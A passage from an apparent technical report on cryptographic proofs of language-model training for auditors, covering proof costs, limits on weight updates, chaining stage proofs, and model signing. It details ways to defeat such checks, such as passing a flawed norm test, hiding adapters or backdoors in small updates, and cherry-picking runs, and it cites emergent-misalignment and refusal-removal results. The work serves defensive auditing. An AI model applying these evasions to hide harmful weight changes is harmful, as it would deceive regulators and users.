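*Distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can also be included in the proof or left out. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the company first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. A prover could commit to that data as an ordinary dataset and leave out the specialists' training. This would reduce the computation needed for the proof, but the auditor wouldn't learn how the specialists had acquired what they passed on. *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't specify whether the 10 percent includes their training.

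For R1, the saving depends on whether the auditor counts R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained first. R1-Zero took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. If the auditor wants a proof of R1's own sequence of checkpoints, R1-Zero doesn't count and the saving is a factor of 62. If the proof must also cover the development of the reasoning method, post-training comes to 147,000 GPU-hours, s is 5 percent, and the saving is a factor of 20.

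The proof has to include some distillation wherever the developer draws the line between proven and unproven training. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short hint where the model made a mistake. For example, if the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the hint can be a list of the available tools. The model with the hint is the teacher, and the update moves the probabilities of the model without the hint towards the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities are part of the loss, so the prover also has to prove the forward pass with the hint.

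Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its synthetic pre-training data. Including it would increase the total and reduce s, so the calculated saving would rise even though the post-training proof would take the same amount of work. A large saving can therefore result from a broad definition of the full proof rather than from a partial proof that takes little work.

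### Discarded runs and shared base models

Discarded runs can inflate the saving in the same way. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models, from pre-training through post-training, accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If a full proof had to cover all of OpenAI's spending instead of only the final run, a proof of the final post-training would look about ten times smaller by comparison.

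Discarded post-training runs, by contrast, reduce the saving if the auditor wants them proved. The Olmo team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. Suppose pre-training takes 90 units of compute, one post-training run takes 10, and the company does five runs and releases the best. Proving only the released run covers 10 of the 100 units used to make the released model, so the saving is a factor of 10. The auditor might ask for proofs of all five runs to see how the company chose. Those proofs cover 50 of the 140 units used in total, so the saving falls to a factor of 2.8. They still wouldn't show that the company had done no other runs.

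The arithmetic is the same when a company releases several models from one base. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. Such a company would have to prove pre-training only once. With five released models and the same numbers, proving everything would take 140 units and proving only the post-training would take 50. The saving over the whole family is again a factor of 2.8, although it would be a factor of 10 for each model on its own.

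### A small modifier and a frontier developer

For a small modifier, the saving stays large under almost any definition. In the earlier example, a LoRA run on 100 million tokens, using a base model trained on 2 trillion, gave a ratio of 30,000. Small reinforcement learning projects also use little compute compared with pre-training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists 3,800 GPU-hours, or about $4,500, for the model DeepScaleR and 96 GPU-hours for the model Open-RS3.

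*Glasseek* (2026) describes a somewhat more typical sequence of stages, which turned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, into a search agent using 240 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning. If we assume for illustration that pre-training the base model took 500,000 GPU-hours, s is 0.35 percent and the saving is a factor of about 280. With k = 3, the saving is a factor of 95.

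A modifier like this couldn't make the full proof because it doesn't have the pre-training data, so the absolute cost of proving its own stage is what matters to it. If a proof takes 100 times as much GPU time as the training, close to the ratio for VeriLoRA's smallest model without commitments, proving Glasseek's 1,776 GPU-hours of training would take 177,600 GPU-hours, or 74 days on 100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the proof would cost about $355,000, compared with about $3,550 for the training. Glasseek's developers also packed texts into sequences of up to 131,072 tokens for supervised fine-tuning, far above FlashProve's limit.

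DeepSeek's reports on V3 and V3.2, published a year apart, show how quickly the time needed to prove post-training can grow for a frontier developer. At the same rough factor of 100, V3's 5,000 processor-hours of post-training would take 500,000 to prove, or three weeks on 1,000 processors. If V3.2's pre-training took about as many processor-hours as V3's, its post-training took at least 266,000. Proving that would occupy 1,000 processors for about three years, or a little over one year after the correction for idle time.

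Post-training's share of compute, s, may not keep rising. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If most of that goes into pre-training, s will fall and the saving will grow again, but the post-training proof will take less compute only if Cursor also does less post-training.

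## Can an auditor check the weight update instead of the procedure?

An auditor who can't wait years for a proof of every training step could settle for a structural bound, which limits only the change from the base weights W₀ to the final weights W₁. Shang and colleagues call this fine-tuning integrity. They describe a protocol for each of three limits, and an auditor can choose which limit to apply to each matrix in the model.

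The *norm* measures the overall size of a change: square every entry, add the squares and take the square root. The *rank* is the smallest width of B and A for which BA equals the change. The remaining measure is a count of the weights that changed. These are the values for three changes to the model with four weights:

| Change to W₀ | Norm | Rank | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training step | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
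| Honest step, but with the lower-right weight set to 5 | 2.05 | 2 | 4 |
| Only the lower-right weight, from 3 to 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The jump from 3 to 8 has the largest norm but passes the strictest useful limits on rank and count. The honest step would fail a limit of one changed weight. An auditor therefore has to know what kind of update to expect before choosing a limit.

### Proving a limit on rank

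The rank protocol turns the change into a polynomial. Counting rows and columns from zero, the entry in row i and column j becomes the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. Ten times the honest update, to avoid decimals, gives

```
| -2  -4 |   =   | -2 | · | 1  2 |
|  1   2 |       |  1 |

-2 - 4Y + X + 2XY   =   (-2 + X)(1 + 2Y)
```

A rank-one matrix always gives a polynomial that splits in this way into one factor in X and one in Y. A matrix of rank r gives a sum of r such products. The company commits to both models and to the factors, which Shang and colleagues call f and g. The auditor then picks a random point (x, y), and the company shows that

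> P₁(x, y) − P₀(x, y) = f₁(x)·g₁(y) + … + f_r(x)·g_r(y),

where P₀ and P₁ are the polynomials of the base and final matrices. At the point (3, 5), the left side of the example is −2 − 20 + 3 + 30 = 11, and the right side is 1 × 11 = 11.

If the company sets the lower-right weight to 5 instead, that entry of the scaled change is 20, and the left side becomes 281, while the factors above still give 11. Committing to different factors wouldn't help, because the matrix now has rank two and no single product equals the new polynomial. As in sumcheck, the random point would almost certainly expose the difference. For matrices up to 4,096 wide and a 256-bit prime, Shang and colleagues put the chance of a false pass below 2⁻²⁴³.

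This argument is standard and correct, but the protocol as printed reveals P₁(x, y), a weighted sum of the secret weights. As with plain sumcheck, the company could prevent this by committing to such values instead of revealing them.

### Proving a limit on the number of changed weights

Here the company commits to the claimed change in each weight and to a list of markers, with 1 for each weight that changed and 0 for the rest. It proves that the markers sum to at most the limit k and that every weight marked 0 has a claimed change of zero. The auditor then draws a random multiplier for each weight and checks that the claimed and true changes give the same weighted sum.

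Suppose the company claims that it changed only the lower-right weight, by 5, and the auditor draws the multipliers 7, 2, 9 and 4. The claimed changes give 4 × 5 = 20. If the company also secretly raised the upper-left weight by 1, the true changes give 27 and the check fails. The secret change would go undetected only if the multipliers canceled it, which has a one in q chance, where q is the size of the finite field.

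The printed list of checks doesn't include a proof that every marker is 0 or 1. Without that proof, a company that changed all four weights could pass a limit of one changed weight by using the markers 1, 1, 1 and −2, because none of them is zero and they add up to 1. An implementation needs to add this check, which is routine.

### Proving a limit on the norm

To check the norm, the auditor gives each weight a random sign. The company multiplies each weight's change by its sign and adds up the results to get a sum called a projection. The changes in the honest update are −0.2, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so the signs +, −, +, + give a projection of 0.5, and +, +, −, − give −0.9. Large updates tend to give projections far from zero. The company repeats this with m sets of signs and proves that every projection lies between −τ and τ, without revealing the projections.

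The auditor must draw the signs after the company has committed to its weights. A company that knew the signs in advance could design a huge update whose projections are all zero.

Shang and colleagues set m and τ from the norm limit ε and an error probability δ:

> m = 4·ln(1/δ)/ε², rounded up, and τ = ε·√(2·ln(2m/δ)).

A limit of 1 and an error probability of 0.01 give 19 projections and a threshold of 4.06. Their theorem states that any update with a norm above 1.34 then fails with at least 99 percent probability, but its proof contains a mistake.

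The proof starts from the correct inequality that a projection of an update with norm N falls *outside* the threshold τ with probability at most 2·exp(−τ²/2N²). For a norm of 1.34, that is at most 2 percent. The proof then uses this 2 percent as an upper limit on the chance that the projection falls *inside* the threshold. That chance is actually about 99.8 percent if the update is spread over many weights. This error appears in both the short proof in the main text and the full proof in the appendix of the later version.

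How much the mistake matters depends on the update. When the update is spread over many weights, its projections roughly follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the update's norm. The middle column below uses that approximation, and the last column is exact.

| Norm of the update | Chance of passing, change spread over many weights | Chance of passing, one changed weight |
|---|---|---|
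| 1 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1.34 | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 44% | 100% |
| 3.3 | 1% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 100% |

The test therefore reliably rejects spread-out updates only if their norm is above about 3.3. If the company changes a single weight by 4, every projection is 4 or −4, and all pass no matter how many sets of signs the auditor draws. In the toy model, the company could raise the lower-right weight from 3 to 7 despite a norm limit of 1.

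The formula for m also depends on the scale of the weights. If the company divided all its weights by 20, the equivalent limit would be 0.05 and the formula would require 7,369 projections instead of 19, although the problem would be the same. With 7,369 projections, the stated guarantee, now 0.088, does roughly hold for spread-out updates, but a single weight could still change by 0.27.

Averaging the squared projections is a small change that would fix most of this. The average estimates the squared norm, whether the company changed one weight or a billion. For the single change of 4, the average is 16, far above the limit of 1. With 1,000 projections, an auditor could distinguish a norm of 1 from a norm of 1.2 more than 99 percent of the time.

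An error probability of 0.01 is also too high if the signs come from hashing the commitments, as is usual in proofs without a live auditor. The company could commit to the same weights again with a new random number to get new signs, repeating this until an oversized update passed. This would take about a hundred attempts on average. The auditor should therefore supply the signs or require an error probability small enough to make retrying impractical.

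### A lower bound with a faulty proof

Shang and colleagues also claim that short proofs are possible only for narrow limits like these. They argue that if a limit allows a fixed fraction of all n weights to change, a proof that is secure even against a company with unlimited computing power must grow in proportion to n.

To show this, they use a puzzle in which Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob has to decide whether the strings differ in at most t places or in at least 3t. They argue that if short proofs existed, a short message would be enough to solve the puzzle, and they cite a result showing that it isn't enough.

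A short message is enough to tell t differences from 3t. If t is a tenth of the string length n, Alice can send her bits at 100 random positions that she and Bob agreed on. Bob will find about 10 differences if the strings differ in t places and about 30 if they differ in 3t, however long the strings are. *One-sided error communication complexity of Gap Hamming Distance* (Klenin and Kozachinskiy, 2016) gives the general formula for the required message length, which is a constant for t against 3t. *The One-Way Communication Complexity of Hamming Distance* (Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2008) proves that the message must grow in proportion to n for the much harder task of telling slightly fewer than n/2 differences from slightly more.

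The earlier version of the fine-tuning paper has a more basic problem. In its formal model the auditor sees both sets of weights, so it can count the differences itself and needs no proof. A corrected theorem may exist, since Klenin and Kozachinskiy show that the message must be long if Bob may never reject a pair that is close enough. But that theorem would matter little to a regulator. As Shang and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of lower bound doesn't apply to proofs whose security depends on a hard mathematical problem, and VeriLoRA's security depends on one.

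### What the prototype shows

The later version of the paper tests a Python prototype on artificial updates and on fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments, so its timings leave out an important part of the real cryptography.

One result doesn't fit the protocol as described. With 40 projections and an error probability of 0.005, the prototype rejected 498 of 500 updates that exceeded the norm limit by 50 percent. With the threshold stated in the paper, it should reject only about 13 percent of spread-out updates of that size, or around 65 of the 500. The prototype may use a tighter threshold.

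The earlier version reported a much larger test, on a transformer with 7 billion parameters. It said that proving all the limits took 8.2 minutes on one A100, that checking the proof took 310 milliseconds, and that the proof was 3.8 MB. It also claimed that the norm test rejects an update 10 percent over the limit with an error probability below 2⁻³⁰, but with the stated threshold the test would almost never reject such an update. The abstract of the later version mentions only artificial benchmarks and GPT-2, so an auditor should treat the figures for 7 billion parameters as unconfirmed.

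Proving a limit should still take far less computation than proving a procedure. At VeriLoRA's speed, committing to the base and final weights of OPT 13B would take about 18 minutes, compared with 46 days to prove the 1,000-step stage in the earlier example. The checks on the change add to this time, but the company does them only once per stage rather than for every training text.

### Merged adapters fail the rank test

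A company that honestly used LoRA may be unable to prove a limit on the rank of its weight update. Developers often merge the adapter into the model after training by computing W + BA and storing the result as 16-bit weights. Storing the result in 16 bits rounds each weight, and the rounding errors don't follow the low-rank pattern, so the difference between the stored weights and W can have a higher rank than BA.

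In the toy model, suppose the format can store only multiples of 0.25. The honest step then gives

```
exact:    | 1.8  0.6 |     stored:   | 1.75  0.5  |     change:   | -0.25  -0.5  |
          | 0.1  3.2 |               | 0     3.25 |               |  0      0.25 |
```

The exact change has rank one, but rounding gives the stored change rank two, so an honest company would fail a rank-one test. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, rounding can raise the rank from 8 to thousands.

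The errors are small, but not always small compared with the update. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, stored values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If an adapter should change such a weight by 0.00005, the stored weight stays the same. If it should change the weight by 0.00007, the stored weight changes by 0.00012. More digits would shrink the errors, but the test would still fail because the polynomial identity has to hold exactly.

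These differences may hardly affect what the model does. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) merged their adapters at every step of reinforcement learning so that standard software could generate the rollouts, but kept the adapters separate for the update. They corrected for the numerical mismatch and found only a negligible difference between the two versions' output probabilities, yet a rank test would accept only one of them.

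The company could run the model with separate adapters instead of merging them. It would then commit to W, B and A, and the auditor would not need a rank protocol, because the width of the adapters already limits the rank. Any later proof about the deployed model would have to use the same three matrices.

If the company wants to merge the adapter into the weights, the auditor could allow a low-rank change plus a small error in each weight. With an allowance of 0.00006 for each of 16.8 million weights, the errors could add up to a norm of 0.25. An adapter that changes a typical weight by 0.0001 has a norm of 0.41, so the company could hide a second update more than half as large inside the allowance. A stricter proof would show that each stored weight is the rounded value of W + BA. That takes one rounding check per weight, which means billions of checks for a large model, but they are needed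 only once per stage.

### What a small update can do

A limit on rank doesn't limit the size of a change, and a rank-one change can give a matrix any output at all for one chosen input. The toy base matrix turns (1, 2) into (4, 6). Suppose the company would rather have (−10, 20). It can add

```
| -2.8  -5.6 |
|  2.8   5.6 |
```

which has rank one. The input (2, −1) gives the same output as before, because the added matrix turns it into zero. In a real model, a change like this could respond to one kind of text and leave many others alone.

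A norm limit does restrict a single matrix. A change with a norm of at most 1 can move the output for (1, 2) by at most √5, or about 2.24, while the change above would move it by 19.8. But a language model has many layers, and each can enlarge a difference from the layer below. If each of 40 layers doubled it, the final difference would be about a trillion times the original. Real models rarely amplify differences that much, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case. The model's words are also chosen by comparing scores, so a small shift can replace a refusal with an answer.

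Experiments on *emergent misalignment* show how broad the effect of a small update can be. A model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as risky financial advice, also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) builds on work from 2025 that produced the effect with a rank-one adapter and provided five datasets that can cause it. The newer study trains Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in one setting with a single rank-one adapter. If the adapted matrix has 5,120 rows and columns, such an adapter consists of 10,240 numbers. The study's title presents the robustness of emergent misalignment as an open question, so an auditor shouldn't assume that every such run produces it. But a limit on rank can't exclude it, because rank one is the strictest limit that still permits any change.

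The rank-one setting also uses a scaling factor of 256. Standard LoRA multiplies BA by the scaling factor divided by the rank, so this setting multiplies BA by 256. The study's rank-32 setting has a scaling factor of 64, which multiplies BA by only 2. A norm limit might catch a strongly scaled rank-one update, but only if the auditor knows what norm an honest run would have.

Shang and colleagues argue that malicious updates differ in structure from honest ones, because removing safety training or inserting a backdoor typically takes coordinated changes across several layers or large changes to particular weights. The misalignment experiments in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) give little support for this. They use the same rank-32 adapters, optimiser settings and batches to misalign models as to realign them. The two kinds of run differ in their data and starting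 weights, so a limit on rank would not distinguish them. A single misalignment run took 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU. More generally, small edits to a model's weights can remove much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Small updates can also make a model more capable. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from another model's worked solutions. On three reasoning benchmarks, rank-one adapters throughout the network gave it 73 to 90 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

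Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and spread them across Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with fixed random matrices. The model then solved about 91 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. With supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers, it solved only 83 percent. They argue that reinforcement learning does better because a reward contains little information but almost all of it is relevant, whereas a written solution also contains many details that don't matter.

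The size of the improvement is less clear than the final score. The untrained model's score is 76 percent in the text but 88.2 percent in a table, which would reduce the gain from 15 points to about 3. The table's scores for the untrained and fully trained models also come from another team's paper. In the same table, training 13 numbers raised the average across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, while full training raised it to 55.2. By these figures, training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the benefit of full training.

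These results may not carry over to other skills or models. The tasks were all in mathematics, where a program can check every answer. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training, and Llama models needed larger updates for the same task. Still, the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also reports that LoRA can match full reinforcement learning even at very low ranks. One study it covers trained LLaMA-7B on human preferences rather than mathematics.

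The 13-number update also shows why counting changed weights can mislead. It has low rank and carries almost no information, but it can change nearly every weight in the adapted matrices, so a strict limit on the count would reject it. A rank limit would accept it, but neither limit measures how much the company taught the model.

### When a limit helps

A limit on the update's rank is most useful when the auditor wants to rule out a large undeclared change. Suppose the company claims to have trained rank-8 adapters on a named open model. If it started from a different model or retrained every weight, the difference from the named model would almost certainly have a rank in the thousands, and the company couldn't pass the test. An honest company would have to keep its adapters unmerged or prove that rounding accounts for the extra rank in the merged weights, but it wouldn't have to disclose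 anything about its data.

The company also doesn't need training logs, so it can prove a limit years after the training if it still has both checkpoints. The training method doesn't affect the difficulty of the proof. Proving the procedure for the reinforcement learning run in the earlier example would take over 20,000 GPU-days, mostly for the updates, but proving a norm limit would take the same work as for a small supervised stage on the same model. Using tools, late rollouts and a secret reward model wouldn't make the proof any harder.

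An auditor can also require parts of the model to stay exactly as they were. If a company says it adapted only the top ten layers, the auditor can subtract the old commitments for the other layers from the new ones and ask for a proof that the differences are zero. The proof rules out any edit to those layers, however small, and rounding isn't a problem because the company didn't update their weights.

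For the layers that do change, the margins need to be set carefully. Shang and colleagues suggest setting the norm limit at two to three times the norm of honest updates. Because their test reliably rejects spread-out updates only above 3.3 times a limit of 1, a company's update could have six or more times the honest norm and still have a chance of passing. For rank, they suggest a limit of twice the adapter's rank if the training method isn't known in advance, which leaves room for a second adapter of the same size. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* adds a second adapter this way in its realignment experiments, merging one rank-32 adapter into the model and then training another. Apart from rounding, the total change has a rank of at most 64, so a company could declare one such stage, secretly add the other and stay within the limit.

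A company could also do a lot of undeclared training elsewhere and transfer the result. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* started with models already trained by reinforcement learning, then trained rank-32 adapters to imitate their output probabilities on 100 problems. The adapters matched those models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks for all four pairs of models tested, with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model. An auditor who checked only the rank would see a small update and no sign of the earlier training.

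If the regulator could get supervised access to both models, it could examine the change more directly. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes a method for finding features that differ between a base model and its fine-tuned version by comparing their internal activations on the same inputs. Its tests include emergent misalignment and planted false facts. Earlier similar methods perform poorly when fine-tuning affects only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, which is also when limits on the weights are least informative.

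## How can stage proofs be joined into a record from base model to deployed model?

A proof of a procedure or of a limit on the update covers one stage, but a company usually puts a model through several stages and conversions before deployment. To join the proofs, the auditor checks that each stage's output commitment is the next stage's input commitment. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, apply this rule to the whole pipeline, from collecting data to answering users. They knew of no working system that covered all of it, and they called for proofs that are easier to link.

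If the company uses the same commitment to the weights in both proofs, the auditor only has to compare two strings. If it commits again with a new random number, it must also prove that both commitments hold the same weights. When one company passes a model to another, it must also hand over the random number, because without it the new owner can't open the commitment or prove anything about it.

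Limits on rank and on the norm add up along the chain, as the rank limits did for the two rank-32 adapters in the previous section.

### Two training stages and two conversions

Suppose the company trains an open base model to follow instructions and then trains safety adapters. It merges the adapters into the weights and quantises the result, rounding each weight to one of a few values to save memory.

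| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | C₀, the base model | C₁ |
| Safety fine-tuning with LoRA | C₁ | C_A, the adapters |
| Merging | C₁ and C_A | C₂ |
| Quantisation | C₂ | C₃, the deployed model |

With the four-weight model, using the earlier training step as instruction tuning, the steps could look like this:

```
after instruction tuning:         adapters BA:
| 1.8  0.6 |                      |  0.1   0.2 |
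| 0.1  3.2 |                      | -0.1  -0.2 |

merged:                           rounded to multiples of 0.5:
| 1.9  0.8 |                      | 2  1 |
| 0    3   |                      | 0  3 |
```

For the merge, the company proves that each merged weight is the sum of the two weights above it. For quantisation, it proves that each deployed weight is a multiple of 0.5 and lies within 0.25 of the merged weight.

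If the company leaves out the proof of merging, the remaining proofs lead from C₀ to the adapters and from C₂ to C₃, but nothing connects the adapters to C₂. The company could have quantised a model that never had safety training, and every proof it submitted would still be valid.

| Missing proof | What the company could have done |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Started the safety stage from a different base model |
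| Safety fine-tuning | Made the adapters in any way and for any purpose |
| Merging | Quantised a model without safety training |
| Quantisation | Deployed any quantised model |

A missing proof is most harmful near the end of the record. If the instruction-tuning proof is missing, the auditor still has a valid record from C₁ to the deployed model, but without the quantisation proof, the whole record may describe a model other than the deployed one.

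Proving a conversion should take little computation, because it needs only about one check per weight, or about 7 billion checks for a 7-billion-parameter model. If that model has 32 layers and 32 heads, it computes about as many attention scores on just 26 texts of 512 tokens, and the 1,000-step stage in the earlier example had 16,000 texts.

Some quantisation methods are harder to prove because they use sample texts to decide whether to round each weight up or down. The company could prove the whole method, or the auditor could accept either neighbouring value. Accepting either value would give the company ample room to alter the model's behaviour, because it could choose between two levels for billions of weights. If sixteen levels cover the range from −0.06 to 0.06, for example, they are 0.008 apart, which is 80 times an adapter change of 0.0001.

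The deployed matrix in the toy example is also identical to the base matrix, because rounding has undone both training stages even though all four proofs are valid. Real quantisation is less drastic. With levels 0.008 apart, a change of 0.0001 moves only about one weight in 80 to a different level, but each of those weights moves by 0.008, so the average change is still about 0.0001. The auditor should still run its tests on the deployed model instead of the checkpoint from safety training.

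### Proofs that use different commitments

Two proof systems may use different kinds of commitment for the same weights. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found in *Artemis* that checking a proof's weights against an outside commitment could take more than 90 percent of the proving time for some models. Their method reduced the overhead of this check for the image network VGG from a factor of 11.5 to 1.1. It only works with polynomial commitments that can be added together, such as Hyrax's, so it doesn't help with every pair of systems.

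The commitment must also depend only on the weights. Akgül and colleagues define their model fingerprint in one place as a hash of the weights and in another as a hash of the previous fingerprint and the latest update. The second kind depends on the sequence of updates that produced the weights, so a later proof that starts from the weights alone couldn't reproduce it.

### Separate proofs or a single proof

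The company can give the auditor one proof per stage or combine them by recursion, just as a prover can combine the proofs of single steps. A combined proof that C₀ leads to C₂ also shows that the first stage's output matches the second stage's input, so the auditor no longer needs to see C₁. A modifier can extend the record in the same way by proving both its own stage and that the proof it received is valid.

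| | Separate proofs | Single recursive proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor stores | Every proof and commitment | One proof and the commitments at both ends |
| What it checks | Each proof and each match | One proof |
| What it learns | The number, order and recipe of the stages | Only what the final statement lists |
| If one stage has no proof | Valid proofs on either side of the gap | No proof from end to end |

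Recursion saves the auditor a lot of time. VeriLoRA's verifier took 3.73 seconds for OPT 13B, and at that speed, checking 16,000 separate text proofs would take almost 17 hours. A laptop could check a single recursive proof in under a second, if the figures from Akgül and colleagues are accurate.

A recursive proof can also hide too much. The company could prove only that some series of permitted stages leads from C₀ to C₃, without revealing how many stages there were or what they did. A regulator should therefore require the final statement to list the recipes in order.

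The regulator should also keep the intermediate commitments. For example, it needs a commitment to each checkpoint to compare the model's refusal score before and after the safety stage. VeriLoRA's commitments to OPT 13B take up 233 MB, but the regulator can store a 32-byte hash of them and request the full commitments when it needs them. The company should keep the separate stage proofs. If someone later finds a bug in the software for one kind of stage, the company can replace that stage's proof and combine the proofs again without redoing the others.

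### What a complete chain leaves open

A complete chain shows that a path exists from the first commitment to the last. Like a single stage proof, it doesn't show how many other runs the company tried, how much compute they took or whether the released checkpoint was typical. Suppose one safety run in twenty happens to leave a harmful behaviour that the company wants to keep. With 60 runs, the company has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one such model, and it can then prove only the run that produced it.

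The chain also can't show how the first model was made, because no stage outputs C₀. Jin and colleagues likewise assume in AFTUNE that the client trusts a base model whose hash the provider publishes.

The chain also contains no dates. A company could deploy one model in March, train a more presentable one in May, and offer the second model's chain as the record for the first. To rule this out, the company would have to publish C₃ before deployment and prove that the service uses it.

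### Models with several ancestors

Developers sometimes combine whole models, often by averaging the weights of two models they fine-tuned from the same base. The proof of this step has two input commitments, and each must be the output of an earlier stage. If the commitments can be added together, the auditor can compute a commitment to the sum of the two models without the company's help.

If one of the two parents has no record, the other's record is of very little use. Suppose the company has proved how it trained the toy model whose lower-right weight is 3.2, but it wants that weight to be 5. It can make a second model that is identical except that this weight is 6.8, and average the two to get exactly the model it wanted. It could reach any other set of weights in the same way, by choosing an unproved parent that cancels out the proved one. If the unproved parent counted for only 1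 percent of the average, it would have to differ from the proved one by 100 times the desired change, and a limit on the norm might rule that out.

In distillation, the ancestor model (the teacher) contributes text or probabilities instead of weights, so the joining rule has to apply to data. The teacher's proofs must end in a commitment to the texts it generated, and the student's training proof must start from that same commitment. At FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second, proving 100 million tokens of teacher text would take about ten and a half days on one H100.

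The teacher model also has a training history. When several teachers are trained from one base, as for DeepSeek-V3.2, the record splits into a branch for each teacher, and the branches rejoin at the student model. The auditor has to decide how far back to follow each branch. If a teacher belongs to another company and is available only as an online service, its branch will probably end at that teacher.

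### From committed weights to the service

Stage proofs end at a commitment, and a proof of inference, such as FlashProve's, extends the record to the service if it refers to the same commitment as the last conversion. Lycklama and colleagues note that a proof of a correct response is generally not useful by itself, because the user can't tell which model produced the response.

AFTUNE's spot checks could also cover responses if the provider served the model with 32-bit numbers, which uses more memory. Jin and colleagues found that rounding errors were roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller with 32-bit numbers than in the 16-bit format.

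Adapters complicate this last link because a provider can keep one base model in memory and attach different adapters for different customers, without ever merging them into the model. The proof of each response then has to show that only the committed adapters were in use. Otherwise, the provider could add a second adapter that cancels the proved safety adapter.

*ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) describes a proof for attached adapters. It is different from the training proof that Liao and colleagues first called zkLoRA. In *ZKLoRA*, a contributor offers an adapter to a buyer who runs the base model, but the contributor wants to keep the adapter's matrices, B and A, secret until the buyer pays. Whenever the computation reaches an adapted matrix, the buyer sends the input x to the contributor, who returns BAx. The contributor later proves that each returned value was calculated with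 the adapter.

Checking a proof takes one or two seconds per adapted matrix. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 80 adapted matrices, each proof took an average of 47 seconds to make, or about an hour in total if the contributor makes them one after another. Preparing the proof system took another 55 seconds per matrix. The test input was only three texts of five tokens.

Roy and colleagues present this as a check that the adapter is compatible with the base model and works as claimed. The proof covers only the multiplication by B and A. It doesn't show how the contributor trained the adapter or whether the adapter improves the answers, although the buyer can judge the answers directly. The buyer also knows that the inputs came from the base model because the buyer computed them, but an outside auditor doesn't know this. Roy and colleagues leave commitments to those inputs for future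 work. The steps they list also don't include a published commitment to the adapter, and a training proof would need one to connect to.

Other parts of the service aren't in the weights. Most chatbots receive a *system prompt*, a text from the operator that comes before the user's message. The provider can commit to this text and prove that a response followed from it, but the same weights may behave quite differently if the provider later changes the prompt. A filter may also block a request or replace an answer. A refusal could therefore come from the model's safety training or from a filter, and the operator can switch off the filter without changing C₃.

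The tokeniser, which turns text into the numbers that the model reads, is also a separate file. If the auditor wants to know what users get, the provider should commit to a complete list of parts, including the weights, adapters, tokeniser, system prompt, filters and sampling settings. Each response proof would then have to refer to that list and cover the filters as well as the model.

### Signed records without proofs of computation

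Companies already sign some of their models, which takes far less computation than proving how they trained them. A company signs a file with a private key that only it should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody hashed it. An attacker who breaks into a download page can replace both the model and the hash next to it, but can't sign the new model without the private key.

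Neither a hash nor a signature shows how the weights were made. A company can sign a model it copied, a model with a backdoor, or a file of random numbers.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that companies sign statements about a model, including which process and inputs produced it. Such a statement can contain the same claim as a stage proof, but the auditor has to take the signer's word for it. The coalition, an industry group, argues that users can stop trusting a signer who makes a false claim. Losing users' trust is a weak deterrent when the data and weights are secret, because the false claim may never be discovered.

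Signed records can follow the joining rule too. The coalition wants a new signature after every fine-tuning, distillation or quantisation, and recommends signing as early as possible. If a company signs only when it publishes, an insider could alter the model between the end of training and the signature.

The main signature format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list with a hash for every file in a model, including its configuration and tokeniser. Fields for training data and hardware were still only planned. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also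 integrated the format.

For ordinary software, build records give more information than signatures on files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides a format for recording how a build system turned source code into a program. Its current version, 1.2, recommends the format but doesn't require it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) list what a similar record for training would contain, including the code version, software libraries, optimiser settings, hashed random seeds, accelerator type and output hashes. An inspector with this record, the data and the same hardware could repeat the run.

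Few models have records like this so far. The abstract of a talk at an OpenSSF conference on 6 October (OpenSSF, 2026) describes AI models as still outside SLSA and similar frameworks. It lists unsigned models, unverifiable training environments, scattered histories and logs that someone could alter unnoticed. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the media-provenance group C2PA, also covers models, datasets and fine-tuning. The C2PA format lets a signed record list several source files, which suits models with several ancestors.

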